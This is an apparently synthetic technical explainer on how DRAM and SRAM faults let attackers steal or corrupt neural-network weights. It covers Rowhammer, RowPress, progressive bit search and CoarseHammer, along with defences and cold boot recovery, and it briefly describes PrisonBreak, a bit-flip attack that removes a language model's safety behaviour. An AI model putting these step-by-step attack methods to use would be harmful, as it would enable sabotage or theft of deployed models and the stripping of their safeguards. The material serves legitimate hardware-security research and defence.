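# How memory cells leak and corrupt data in neural network accelerators

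## Accelerator memory, its two kinds of cell, and the attackers considered

A neural network accelerator is a processor designed to run neural networks quickly, mostly by doing thousands of multiplications and additions at the same time. It multiplies two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Weights are the values learned in training, and together they make up the model. Activations are the network's inputs and the intermediate results passed from one layer to the next. Smart cameras and other edge devices contain small accelerators, and data centres use large ones, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which count as accelerators here.

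Weights and activations spend most of their time in memory, which is made of bit cells, circuits that each store a single bit. In software a bit is 0 or 1, but the cell stores it as an analogue quantity, either a voltage or a small amount of charge. Charge leaks away, activity in one row of cells disturbs the next, transistors drift with age, and the current through a cell depends on the bit it stores. Someone with the right access can use these effects to read a bit they should not see, or to change it. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that such weaknesses are inherent in the hardware, so a designer cannot simply remove them as a programmer would fix a bug.

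### From DRAM to the arithmetic units

Accelerators use two kinds of memory. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and must be refreshed, or periodically rewritten, before the charge leaks away. Static random-access memory (SRAM) stores each bit in a loop of two inverters for as long as the power stays on. SRAM is faster, at about 1 nanosecond per access compared with 10 to 100 for DRAM, but an SRAM cell occupies 10 to 15 times the area of a DRAM cell, according to Drapatz's doctoral thesis, *Parametric Reliability of 6T-SRAM Core Cell Arrays* (Munich, 2012). Chips therefore carry megabytes of SRAM and rely on DRAM for gigabytes of storage.

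Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running image models on cameras and sensors, has about 8 MB of SRAM. A model's weights start in the host computer's DRAM. According to Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler*, the manual for the software that prepares models for the chip, the compiler decides in advance which layers to keep in SRAM, and it stores a layer there whole or not at all. Before the first inference (one run of the model on an input), a small program copies the chosen weights into SRAM, where they stay for later runs until another model displaces them. The chip reads the remaining layers' weights from external memory on every run. Inside the chip, the weights go to a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units through which data moves in step.

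Many ordinary models do not fit in on-chip memory. In *Collaborative Processing for Multi-Tenant Inference on Memory-Constrained Edge TPUs*, Ng, Hanafy and colleagues (2026) found that loading weights from the host took up 20.2% of the running time for DenseNet201 and 62.4% for InceptionV4, both image classifiers. Accelerators of this kind load weight and activation arrays into on-chip memory one part at a time, and each part is called a tile.

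The same journey has more stages on a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's B200 has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of DRAM that comes in stacks inside the processor's package. Other GPUs use GDDR, DRAM chips that sit beside the processor on the circuit board. A tile of weights passes from HBM through a large shared SRAM cache, called L2, to one of 148 compute blocks known as streaming multiprocessors, where it is stored in a local SRAM called shared memory. The matrix units, or tensor cores, read it from shared memory or from a separate 256 KB SRAM in the same block. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) measured this separate SRAM in detail and found it most efficient with tiles of 64 by 64 numbers, which take up 4 KB at eight bits each. Its total capacity across all 148 blocks is 37 MB, about one five-thousandth of the HBM.

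The newer Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB of HBM and, according to NVIDIA, can read it at up to 22 TB per second. At that rate, reading all of it once takes about 13 milliseconds. This difference in traffic matters for security because a weight can occupy the same SRAM cells for months on an Edge TPU that runs one small model, whereas on a GPU serving a large language model, weights are stored in DRAM and held in SRAM only briefly.

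### The six-transistor SRAM cell

An inverter is a pair of transistors whose output is the opposite of its input. One transistor pulls the output up to the supply voltage when the input is low, and the other pulls it down to ground when the input is high. If two inverters each drive the other's input, the loop has two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1. Two access transistors connect the two sides of the loop to a pair of wires called bitlines, which run past every cell in the column. A third wire, the wordline, runs along the row and switches the access transistors on and off.

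While the wordline is off, the cell holds its bit because each inverter keeps the other in its current state. To read the bit, the circuitry charges both bitlines to the supply voltage and then switches the wordline on. The side of the cell that stores 0 starts to drain its bitline to ground, and a sense amplifier at the end of the column detects the slight fall in voltage. To write a bit, a driver holds one bitline at ground. The access transistor pulls down the voltage on that side of the cell until the opposite inverter switches, and the loop settles in its new state.

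The transistors must keep a read from flipping the stored bit but still let a write change it. During a read, current from the charged bitline flows into the side of the cell that stores 0 and raises its voltage somewhat above ground. If the voltage rises past the switching point of the opposite inverter, the read flips the bit. A cell that strongly resists this is also harder to write. Designers balance the two requirements through the relative strengths of the transistors. *Design and Simulation of 6T SRAM Array* (London, 2025) lists the pull-down transistor as strongest, the access transistor as intermediate and the pull-up transistor as weakest.

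The usual measure of a cell's resistance to noise is its static noise margin, the smallest steady unwanted voltage that flips the cell when applied at the inputs of both inverters. To find it, engineers plot one inverter's output voltage against its input voltage, then add the other inverter's curve with the axes swapped. The curves enclose two lobes, like a butterfly's wings, and the margin is the side length of the largest square that fits inside the smaller lobe. Calhoun and Chandrakasan, in *Analyzing Static Noise Margin for Subthreshold SRAM in 65nm CMOS*, note that even a perfect cell cannot have a margin above half the supply voltage. They attribute the cell's weakness during reads to the voltage divider formed by the access and pull-down transistors.

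Drapatz simulated a cell in a 65-nanometre process with a nominal supply of 1.2 volts. At 25 °C, the margin was 468 millivolts while the cell held its bit and 243 millivolts during a read. At 125 °C, the margins fell to 436 and 220 millivolts.

A lower supply voltage shrinks the margin too. London gives a linear approximation:

static noise margin ≈ k × (supply voltage − retention voltage)

Here k is about one half for ideal transistors, and the retention voltage is the lowest supply voltage at which the cell still keeps its bit. At that voltage the margin is zero, so any disturbance determines which value the cell ends up holding.

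Retention voltage varies from cell to cell because manufacturing leaves small differences between transistors. The threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on, has a standard deviation that Drapatz puts at around 40 millivolts for this process. In an array of a million cells or more, there is a small chance that a single cell lies as far as six standard deviations out, or 240 millivolts, which is roughly half the threshold voltage. As the supply voltage falls, cells therefore fail one by, one starting with those whose transistors are most mismatched. In the measured arrays, the supply could drop from 1.2 to about 0.6 volts before the first cells flipped under read conditions.

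An idle SRAM cell still draws some current because its transistors leak even when they are off. Drapatz measured about 25 microamperes for a one-megabit array at room temperature, or 24 picoamperes per cell. SRAM needs no refresh because the power supply replaces the charge that leaks away.

### The DRAM cell

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which stores charge, and an access transistor, which connects the capacitor to a bitline. Nothing in the cell restores lost charge. In most designs, some cells represent a 1 with a charged capacitor and others with an empty one. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) uses the standard names for these, true cells and anti-cells. Knowing a cell's type helps in reconstructing decayed data, because leakage pushes a true cell towards 0 and an anti-cell towards 1.

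Cells form rows and columns in a grid called a subarray, several subarrays make a bank, and a chip has a number of banks that can work on different requests side by side. The memory controller cannot address a cell on its own. It has to open, or activate, a whole row, in a sequence that *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) sets out for the HBM2 generation:

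1. The bitlines start at a reference level, half the supply voltage. The activate command switches on the wordline and connects every cell in the row to its bitline.
2. Each cell shares its charge with the bitline and moves the voltage slightly up or down. Sense amplifiers detect the direction and drive the bitline all the way to the supply voltage or to zero. The full row now sits in these amplifiers, which together form the row buffer.
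3. The controller reads or writes the columns it needs.
4. A precharge command switches the wordline off and returns the bitlines to the reference level.

Reading a cell partly empties or fills its capacitor, because the capacitor shares charge with the bitline. In the second step, the amplifiers also restore the capacitor's full value while the row is still open.

In a cell with a 10-femtofarad capacitor, the difference between a readable bit and an unreadable one is about 31,000 electrons. If the memory runs at around 1 volt, a full cell is about 0.5 volts above the half-supply reference. Charge is capacitance times voltage, so the difference in charge is 10 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ coulombs, and one electron carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The signal is weaker on the bitline because the charge spreads over a much longer wire. If the bitline has ten times the capacitance of the cell, the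 0.5 volts shrink to 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 45 millivolts.

The controller must refresh a cell before those electrons are gone. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) gives the usual refresh window, the time within which the controller must rewrite every row, as 64 milliseconds for DDR4 and 32 for DDR5, two generations of ordinary computer memory. The HBM2 study also cites 32 milliseconds, with one refresh command every 3.9 microseconds on average, or some 8,200 commands per window. Even a leak of about one electron per microsecond is too much, because it drains 31,000 electrons in 32 milliseconds. That is 0.16 picoamperes, less than a hundredth of the current the idle SRAM cell draws.

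Most cells at room temperature hold their values for much longer than the 64-millisecond refresh window. Wood (2023), in *Overview of Modern Memory Security Concerns*, reports that stored values take on the order of seconds to decay naturally. The window is shorter because it has to suit the leakiest cells at the highest permitted temperature. Heat speeds up leakage, and *PuDHammer* (2025) gives 85 °C as the limit for this window.

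### How the bits spell a number

An attacker who recovers or flips a bit needs to know what it stood for. Three formats are common for weights.

INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127 in eight bits. The first bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Software stores a scale factor separately and multiplies by it to recover the real weight. The Edge TPU accepts only 8-bit models, as Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* explains.

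FP16 and bfloat16 both use sixteen bits and work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent, and the rest give the fraction. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction),

where the bias, a fixed offset that allows negative exponents, is 15 in FP16 and 127 in bfloat16. FP16 spends more of its bits on precision and tops out at 65,504. The wider exponent of bfloat16 reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸, at the price of three bits of precision.

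| Format | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | The weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | within the number | none | none | 01100000 (96, with a scale of 1/128) |
| FP16 | 1 bit | 5 bits | 10 bits | 0 01110 1000000000 |
| bfloat16 | 1 bit | 8 bits | 7 bits | 0 01111110 1000000 |

An error in the last fraction bit has a negligible effect on a weight, while an error in the exponent multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two, sometimes a very large one. Recent GPUs also support eight-, six- and four-bit formats, which fit more weights into each row of memory.

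### Three attackers and what they are after

The most powerful attacker has physical possession of the device and can cut its power, cool it, lower its supply voltage, attach probes, remove the memory chips from the board or point a laser at the processor. Wood's examples of such access include lost, stolen and confiscated equipment, interception in the supply chain, and brief access to an unattended machine. Edge accelerators are likely targets because cameras, drones and sensors are often within anyone's reach. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, add that such devices tend to have little protection against tampering.

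A second attacker is a tenant, who has no physical access to the hardware but runs programs on an accelerator shared with other customers. Cloud providers divide GPUs among users by giving them turns or by splitting the chip, and NVIDIA builds partitioning into Rubin. The tenant can't control voltage or temperature, but can choose which of their own memory addresses to access and how often. This gives them some physical influence over DRAM cells that belong to someone else.

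The third attacker can only send inputs through a website or programming interface and read the answers. Without control over addresses or a view of the hardware, this attacker can hardly affect a memory cell deliberately, although Wood notes variants of DRAM disturbance that work over a network. Queries mostly make the other two attackers stronger. Lee and colleagues report that an attacker who can cause a hardware fault can send the same input before and after it and work out weights from the change in the answer.

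Attackers may want to steal the weights, steal the inputs or cause wrong outputs. Weights are valuable because training is expensive. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training models on the scale of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Weights can also retain pieces of the training data, including medical records. Inputs can be private too, as a patient's scan is, but they are harder to steal because they stay in memory only for the length of a query. To cause wrong outputs, an attacker has to change bits rather than read them. The aim may be to make the model misclassify one particular image or to make the whole model useless.

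### How the MIT survey divides the vulnerabilities

Lee and colleagues sort hardware attacks by how much of the system the defender can still trust. In their first scenario, the accelerator chip is trusted and the attacker can reach only the external DRAM and the bus that connects it. The attacker can read DRAM after the power is cut, flip its bits with electromagnetic pulses, lasers or repeated access to neighbouring rows, or eavesdrop on the bus. In the second scenario, the attacker can also target the chip itself by measuring its power consumption or radiation, disturbing its clock or power supply, or reading out its SRAM. The third scenario covers hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits added during design or manufacture and have little to do with the physics of memory cells.

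*Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, by Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, instead sorts attacks by technique into fault injection, side channels (unintended signals such as power consumption) and trojans. The MIT division is more useful for memory because it nearly matches the division between DRAM and SRAM and reflects what designers assume. Two proposals for secure accelerators, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) and *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026), treat everything outside the chip as untrusted and everything inside it as beyond an attacker's reach. Some GPU designs also treat HBM as trusted because it shares the processor's package.

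Lee and colleagues describe two ways to read SRAM that contradict the assumption about on-chip memory. One keeps the cells powered while the rest of the chip shuts down, and the other exploits traces that a long-stored secret leaves in the cells. At the time of the survey, researchers had demonstrated both only on general-purpose microprocessors, but Lee and colleagues think the same methods could work on accelerator SRAM. There is no reason in the cell circuit to doubt this, but chips differ in how they route power and whether they clear their memory at start-up, so only testing a particular accelerator can show whether the methods work on it.

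The survey also lists five features that set accelerators apart from the processors and encryption chips on which most hardware attacks were developed:

- Accelerators follow fixed schedules. Their instructions contain no branches that depend on the data, so the timing of individual operations gives away little.
- Many arithmetic units work in parallel, and a probe picks up the sum of their activity.
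- The secret is very large. An encryption key has 128 or 256 bits, whereas 8 MB of weights has 64 million.
- Neural networks tolerate noise. One wrong bit in a key ruins everything encrypted with it, but a random error in a weight usually does little harm, so a saboteur has to pick the bits with care.
- The model is often unknown. Encryption algorithms are public standards, while a network may have any architecture, number format or pattern of zeros.

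Lee and colleagues present these mainly as obstacles for the attacker, and they are obstacles for someone trying to infer weights from power consumption. Several of them are less of an obstacle to an attacker who reads the cells directly. A copy of the memory contains all the weights at once, however many units were going to multiply them. Tolerance of noise helps this attacker, because a copy with some wrong bits can still give a working model. Fixed schedules also help, because inference leaves the weights unchanged and in the same place for long periods. The unknown model remains a difficulty, since a dump of raw bits is of little use until the attacker knows where each layer begins and in which format it is stored. On some devices that information is public. In an attack on a commercial edge accelerator that the survey describes, for example, the storage format came from an open-source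 protocol.

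## What wrong bits do to a neural network

A neural network adds up the products of many weights and activations, so a small error in one weight usually has little effect on the sum. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. Because of this tolerance, a thief can use an imperfect copy of a network, such as one taken from DRAM after a power cut.

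Random errors occasionally cause serious damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) randomly flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits of OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, and repeated the experiment 500 times with different random bits. In most trials the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed close to normal, but in 26 it rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. Further tests found single bits that could cause this kind of failure when flipped alone.

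A thief can accept those odds, since about 95% of such copies would stay below the failure threshold and the thief would notice a bad one as soon as they ran it. The positions of the most damaging bits depend mainly on the number format.

### One flip in a weight of 0.05

FP16 stores a weight of 0.05 as about 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. Adding the bias of 15 to the exponent of −5 gives a stored exponent of 10, or 01010 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 11010, or 26, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹¹, about 3,277. In bfloat16, the top exponent bit counts for 128 instead of 16, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ and gives about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Multiplying that by an activation of about 20 gives a number too large for bfloat16 to hold.

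A flipped bit cannot change an INT8 weight by as much. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5. Quantisation, which converts weights to whole numbers, then uses steps of 0.5 ÷ 127, or about 0.0039, so a weight of 0.05 is stored as 13. The sign bit is worth 128 steps, more than any other bit. Flipping it turns 13 into −115, which represents a weight of about −0.45. This is a large error, but the corrupted weight is still smaller in magnitude than the largest weight in the layer.

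| Format | 0.05 as stored | After the most damaging flip | Change from flipping the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0 01010 1001100110 | about 3,277 | 0.00003 |
| bfloat16 | 0 01111010 1001101 | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 0.0002 |
| INT8, scale 0.5/127 | 00001101 | −0.45 | 0.004 |

The direction of the flip matters as well. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0. Only a flip from 0 to 1 can make these weights huge, while a flip from 1 to 0 elsewhere in the exponent shrinks them towards zero. Hong and colleagues counted damaging flips by direction in five models, and every one was from 0 to 1. Leakage from a DRAM true cell turns 1s into 0s, so it does little harm to a floating-point model unless the memory controller scrambled the bits before storing them. Neither direction is safe in INT8, where flipping the sign bit of −5 from 1 to 0 turns it into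 123.

Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers with weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format with the same eight-bit exponent as bfloat16. They flipped every bit in the smallest models and a sample of the bits in the larger ones. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. In most models, 40 to 50% of the weights were vulnerable, and all 19 had at least one weight where a single flip reduced accuracy by over 90%.

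A huge weight does damage by producing a huge activation, which outweighs everything else in the layers that follow. Many networks pass activations through the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so prevents much of the damage from negative weights. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a variant that lets negative numbers through, the share of vulnerable weights in a small digit classifier rose from 50% to 99%.

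So many weights are vulnerable that an attacker hardly needs to choose which bits to flip. Hong and colleagues estimated that one random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of seriously damaging VGG16, a large image classifier. They then used records of the weak cells in 12 memory set-ups to simulate Rowhammer, which flips bits in a DRAM row by repeatedly activating nearby rows. The simulated attacker could not control where in the program's memory the flips landed, but an average of 15.6 out of 25 attempts per set-up seriously damaged the model, and only 6 of all 300 attempts crashed the program. GPUHammer, a later attack on an NVIDIA graphics card, used the same exponent bit to wreck image classifiers.

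### How a bit search works

Quantised models looked much safer. Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable weights at all in an 8-bit version of a digit classifier. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, another image classifier, and its accuracy fell by just 0.6%. They then developed progressive bit search, which looks for the smallest set of flips that ruins a model. It works by increasing the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones:

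1. Run a small batch of inputs through the model and compute the loss. Rakin and colleagues used the undamaged model's own answers as the desired outputs, so the attacker needs some typical inputs but no correct labels.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient for every bit, that is, how steeply the loss would change with that bit.
3. In each layer, pick the bit with the steepest gradient. Flip it if the gradient indicates that this would raise the loss, measure the new loss, and restore the bit.
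4. Compare the layers, and make the flip permanent in the one where the loss rose most.
5. Repeat the process on the altered model until its accuracy is no better than guessing.

The gradient for a bit follows from the way INT8 spells a number. If bit *i* contributes 2ⁱ steps to the weight, then

gradient for bit *i* = gradient for the weight × scale × 2ⁱ,

with −2⁷ in place of 2ⁱ for the sign bit. The search therefore favours the high bits of sensitive weights. A gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change, and 128 steps is a large one, which is why the third step measures the real loss before the search commits to a flip. The ranking also has to start afresh each time, because every flip alters how sensitive the model is to the next.

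Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes, by flipping 13 of 93 million bits. They assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen bit.

### What real memory allows

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) dropped that assumption and attacked models on a real desktop computer with an Intel processor and DDR3 memory. The attack therefore reached the main memory of an ordinary processor, not that of an accelerator. The attacker ran a program without special privileges on the same machine, knew the weights and could read the model file.

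An operating system allocates memory in pages, typically of 4 KB. An attacker can influence which physical page holds a given part of the model, but not where each bit sits within the page. The attacker can therefore flip a chosen weight bit only if the page has a weak cell at that position that flips in the needed direction. Yao and colleagues first mapped the weak cells, then searched for bits to flip, skipping any that had no matching cell. They also allowed only one target bit per page, because a page with weak cells at two required positions is much harder to find.

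An attack that flipped chosen bits reduced 12 image and speech classifiers to about chance accuracy or below. It took 2 flips for MobileNet-V2 and 24 for ResNet-18, and the part of the attack that ran against the live model took less than ten minutes. The attack had to flip only the chosen bits, because extra flips reduced the damage.

The memory in this test was very weak, with about 600,000 flippable bits. To estimate what would happen on better chips, Yao and colleagues repeated the search with random subsets of the weak cells. With only one in a thousand of those cells, AlexNet and VGG-11 still failed, but VGG-16 and ResNet-20 did not fall to the target accuracy. Twenty flips would have ruined ResNet-20 if the attacker could have chosen any bits. But it is the smallest of the four networks and occupies few pages, so there are fewer chances for a damaging bit to land on a weak cell.

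RowPress disturbs DRAM by keeping a row open for a long time, whereas Rowhammer opens and closes it many times. In *Compromising the Intelligence of Modern DNNs*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) mapped the cells that each method flipped in a Samsung DDR4 chip, then limited a bit search to weights that would fall on those cells. RowPress flipped up to 20 times as many bits as Rowhammer in the same time, which gave the search more candidates. Across 11 models, the search needed 8 to 45 flips with the RowPress map and 26 to 143 with the Rowhammer map.

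Those maps come from one chip on a test board, with refresh and an error-correcting code switched off. They support the comparison between the two methods, but they do not show that a program on a normal computer could produce the same flips.

A precise attack also depends on the weights staying the same, so further training outdates the attacker's list of target bits. The flips alter only the copy in memory, so reloading the model from an intact file removes them.

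### Large language models

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, found that a single bit flip can ruin even language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their search considers only flips that leave the weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer, because flipping an exponent bit can produce infinities or invalid numbers, which cause visible errors. In a layer with weights from −1 to 1, the search would reject a flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 but accept one that turns it into −0.5.

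Each weight receives a score:

score = |gradient for the weight| × largest change from one permitted flip

The search then tests the highest-scoring candidates on the model. No permitted change can exceed the layer's range, so the search can skip any weight whose gradient multiplied by that range is too small to reach the top 100. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

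Guo and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on a general-knowledge exam and a sentiment classification task. In bfloat16, flipping one bit reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both. Llama 3.1 8B had answered 68% of the exam questions correctly, and the search found 52 bits that could each push its accuracy below chance. When only INT8 weights could be attacked, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 examples and the best of three runs, so the results show that such bits exist but provide little evidence of how common they are.

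*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much the effect of a single flipped bit varies. The researchers used five search methods to select 64 bits each in three public language models, then flipped the bits one at a time in software, with the affected weights in INT8. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits selected by AttentionBreaker each reduced accuracy by at least half when flipped. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the bits selected by AttentionBreaker had this effect, and only three of those selected by progressive bit search did. Gemma was also the most resistant family in the INT8 tests by Guo and colleagues, where two of the three failed attacks were on Gemma models. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma has fewer of the extreme activations through which an error can spread, but have not tested this.

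Wang and colleagues also found evidence that an attacker may not need to know a model's exact weights. Developers often take a public language model, add image processing and train it further. The team flipped the same bit positions in nine models made this way, without searching for new ones. In all three models built on Llama-2-7B, flipping any one of the 64 AttentionBreaker bits removed at least half of the model's accuracy, although most of those bits had done less damage in Llama-2-7B itself. An attacker may therefore be able to find vulnerable bits in a freely downloaded model and use them against a private model derived from it.

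### Changing only chosen outputs

Some attacks try to avoid the attention that a sudden, total loss of accuracy is likely to attract. Hong and colleagues looked for single bit flips that would make a classifier mistake one particular image for a chosen class while lowering its overall accuracy by less than 5%. Such flips were rarer than destructive ones but still numerous. For one pair of classes, a version of AlexNet had 8,000 weights in which such a flip would work. Yao and colleagues tried a less selective attack. They ran the bit search only on images from one chosen class and used 18 flips to make ResNet-20 assign 99.63% of all test images to that class.

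An attack on a language model can target a type of behaviour. PrisonBreak, which both *TFL* (2026) and *SilentStriker* (2025) describe, disables a model's safety mechanisms with 5 to 25 bit flips, so the model will produce harmful content but performs the same in normal use. *SilentStriker* presents an attack designed to make a model give wrong answers in fluent language. GenBFA, an earlier attack on 8-bit language models, needed only 3 to 10 flips according to Guo and colleagues, but the damaged models produced gibberish that any user would notice.

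### CoarseHammer: hitting the weights that stay large

Quantisation leaves a few numbers at high precision. A layer's biases, which it adds to its sums, are usually stored as 32-bit integers, and the weights that keep a language model's activations in a normal range often remain floating-point. These numbers are a tiny part of the model, so keeping them at high precision takes little extra memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack based on them.

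Flipping a bit in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps, but flipping one of the higher bits in a 32-bit bias can change it by millions. Flipping bit *k* changes the bias by its scale × 2ᵏ, regardless of its previous value. In an 8-bit ResNet18, a random flip in one of the high-precision arrays lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of zero for a random flip in the 8-bit weights. CoarseHammer therefore doesn't search for specific bits and accepts a flip anywhere in the chosen arrays. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, which determines each array's size and format, but doesn't need the weights, gradients or test data.

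Abumandour and colleagues first assumed that any bit in these arrays could flip. Their attack reduced each of six image and speech classifiers and four language models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, and successful runs needed a median of 24 flips or fewer. When the owner kept training the six classifiers during the attack, four still fell to guessing in every run, but ResNet50 recovered often enough to stay above guessing in 56% of its runs.

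When memory has few weak cells, an attack that can use any of many bits is much more likely to work than one that needs specific bits. Suppose one cell in 100 million can flip, and the attacker has tested 1 GiB of memory, or 262,144 pages. The chance of finding a weak cell at one exact position in a page is about 262,144 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.26%. For a list of 28 exact bits, Abumandour and colleagues calculate a chance of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. The chance of finding a weak cell under at least one of CoarseHammer's many target bits is 95% or higher. On simulated memory of this quality, CoarseHammer reduced models' accuracy to the level of guessing in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search, DeepHammer and a third attack, B3FA, never did. When a 10% loss of accuracy counted as success, DeepHammer did better in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and memory.

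The attack also worked on an Intel server with DDR4 memory and target row refresh, a built-in defence against Rowhammer. Linux loaded the model at different addresses each time, and the attacker had no access to the model file. Median accuracy still fell to at most 0.3 percentage points above guessing for nine of the ten models. The exception, ResNet50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. This server had about 37 weak cells per million, thousands of times more than the best simulated memory, so the evidence that the attack works when weak cells are sparse still comes from simulation.

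The attacker must still run a program on the same machine and influence where the arrays go in DRAM. Abumandour and colleagues point out that their method does not work on an accelerator that keeps its biases in on-chip SRAM.

### Defences in the model and around it

Quantisation still works well against random flips, and using fewer bits also makes bit search harder. Abumandour and colleagues cite work in which reducing weights to a single bit raised the average number of flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. Biases and other high-precision numbers cannot be reduced in the same way because the model would lose too much accuracy.

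Clipping limits the size of activations so that one very large value cannot dominate the others. Hong and colleagues capped AlexNet's activations at 6, and the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%, but accuracy on normal images dropped from 57% to 40%. When they set each layer's cap at the highest value seen in normal use, accuracy did not change and 5% of the weights remained vulnerable.

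Clipping does very little against CoarseHammer. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a clipping method, and the attack succeeded just as often as before. An 8-bit network already clips its activations to the range of an 8-bit number, and Ranger's limits were the same in 91% of the layers. A corrupted bias can also hold part of a layer at the maximum permitted value for every input, and clipping doesn't correct this because the value is within bounds.

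Aegis, another defence, adds extra classifiers along the network and uses a randomly chosen one to answer each input, so damage in a late layer affects only some of the answers. With Aegis, progressive bit search needs up to 38 times as many flips. CoarseHammer needed a median of 6 flips to ruin a ResNet18 protected by Aegis, compared with 4 without it, because most of CoarseHammer's targets are in early layers that feed nearly all the classifiers.

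Yao and colleagues tested whether guarding the most sensitive bits would protect VGG-16. In each round, they marked the bits that their search had found as protected, then searched again. After ten rounds the attack was still about as effective, because the model had plenty of other sensitive bits.

Checksums can cover more of the model. A checksum is a short value that the system computes from a block of weights when it loads them and again later; if the two values differ, something has changed. To save time, the existing schemes that Abumandour and colleagues review concentrate on the parts of the model that a gradient-based search is likely to target. RADAR protects the most significant bits of 8-bit weights, HASHTAG checks the layers that such a search would target, and NeuroPots plants and checks decoy weights that attract the search. CoarseHammer targets other parts of the model. Extending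 the checks to the high-precision arrays should add little overhead, since these arrays hold less than 0.04% of the bits in the four language models, but Abumandour and colleagues did not test this.

A runtime monitor tracks the model's behaviour instead of its weights. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds counters to an accelerator that record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations equal to zero and how widely the values spread. A small classifier on the chip compares these with the normal pattern. It detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models and between 74% and 95% on language models. In a 28-nanometre chip design, the monitor added less than 4% to the area and about 10% to the time per inference.

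After an alarm, BARE-AI looks for the layers whose activations have shifted most and resets weights that look abnormal for their layer. This restored vision models to nearly their original accuracy but only partly repaired language models. The bit flips that Guo and colleagues search for would be hard to repair this way, because the altered weight stays within its layer's usual range.

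## Recovering data from DRAM after power is cut

Most bits in DRAM stay readable for a short time after power is cut, because cells lose their charge gradually, and at different rates, once refresh stops. In a cold boot attack, an attacker restores power before too much data is lost, sometimes cooling the chips to gain time, and copies what the memory held. The copy is often accurate enough for a stolen neural network to work.

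### How the charge drains away

*Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022), a dissertation on DRAM errors, lists nine routes by which charge leaves the capacitor. Some charge leaks through the access transistor even when it is off, some through the capacitor's insulator, and some to neighbouring cells. Which route matters most depends on the chip's design, temperature and voltage.

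A simple model treats all the routes together as one very large resistor. The voltage on a full cell then falls as

voltage after time *t* = starting voltage × e^(−*t*/τ),

where τ is the capacitance multiplied by the leakage resistance. The sense amplifier compares the cell with half the supply voltage, so a full cell begins to read as empty when its voltage has halved, at about 0.7τ. Real amplifiers need some margin and fail a little earlier. An empty cell has no charge to lose and goes on reading as empty.

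A cell's retention time is how long it can go without refresh before losing its bit, and it varies widely. In *An Experimental Study of Data Retention Behavior in Modern DRAM Devices*, Liu, Jaiyen and colleagues paused refresh on 248 DDR3 chips from five manufacturers at 45 °C. No cell failed in less than 1.5 seconds, and after six seconds fewer than one in 10,000 had failed. These chips still had power. Data disappears faster without it, probably because an unpowered chip can no longer hold its access transistors firmly off.

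Only charged cells change, so true cells decay towards 0 and anti-cells towards 1. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) use "ground state" for the value a cell decays to. In one of their memory modules, blocks with a ground state of 0 alternated with blocks with a ground state of 1. Typically, only about 0.05% of cells decayed to the opposite value from their neighbours.

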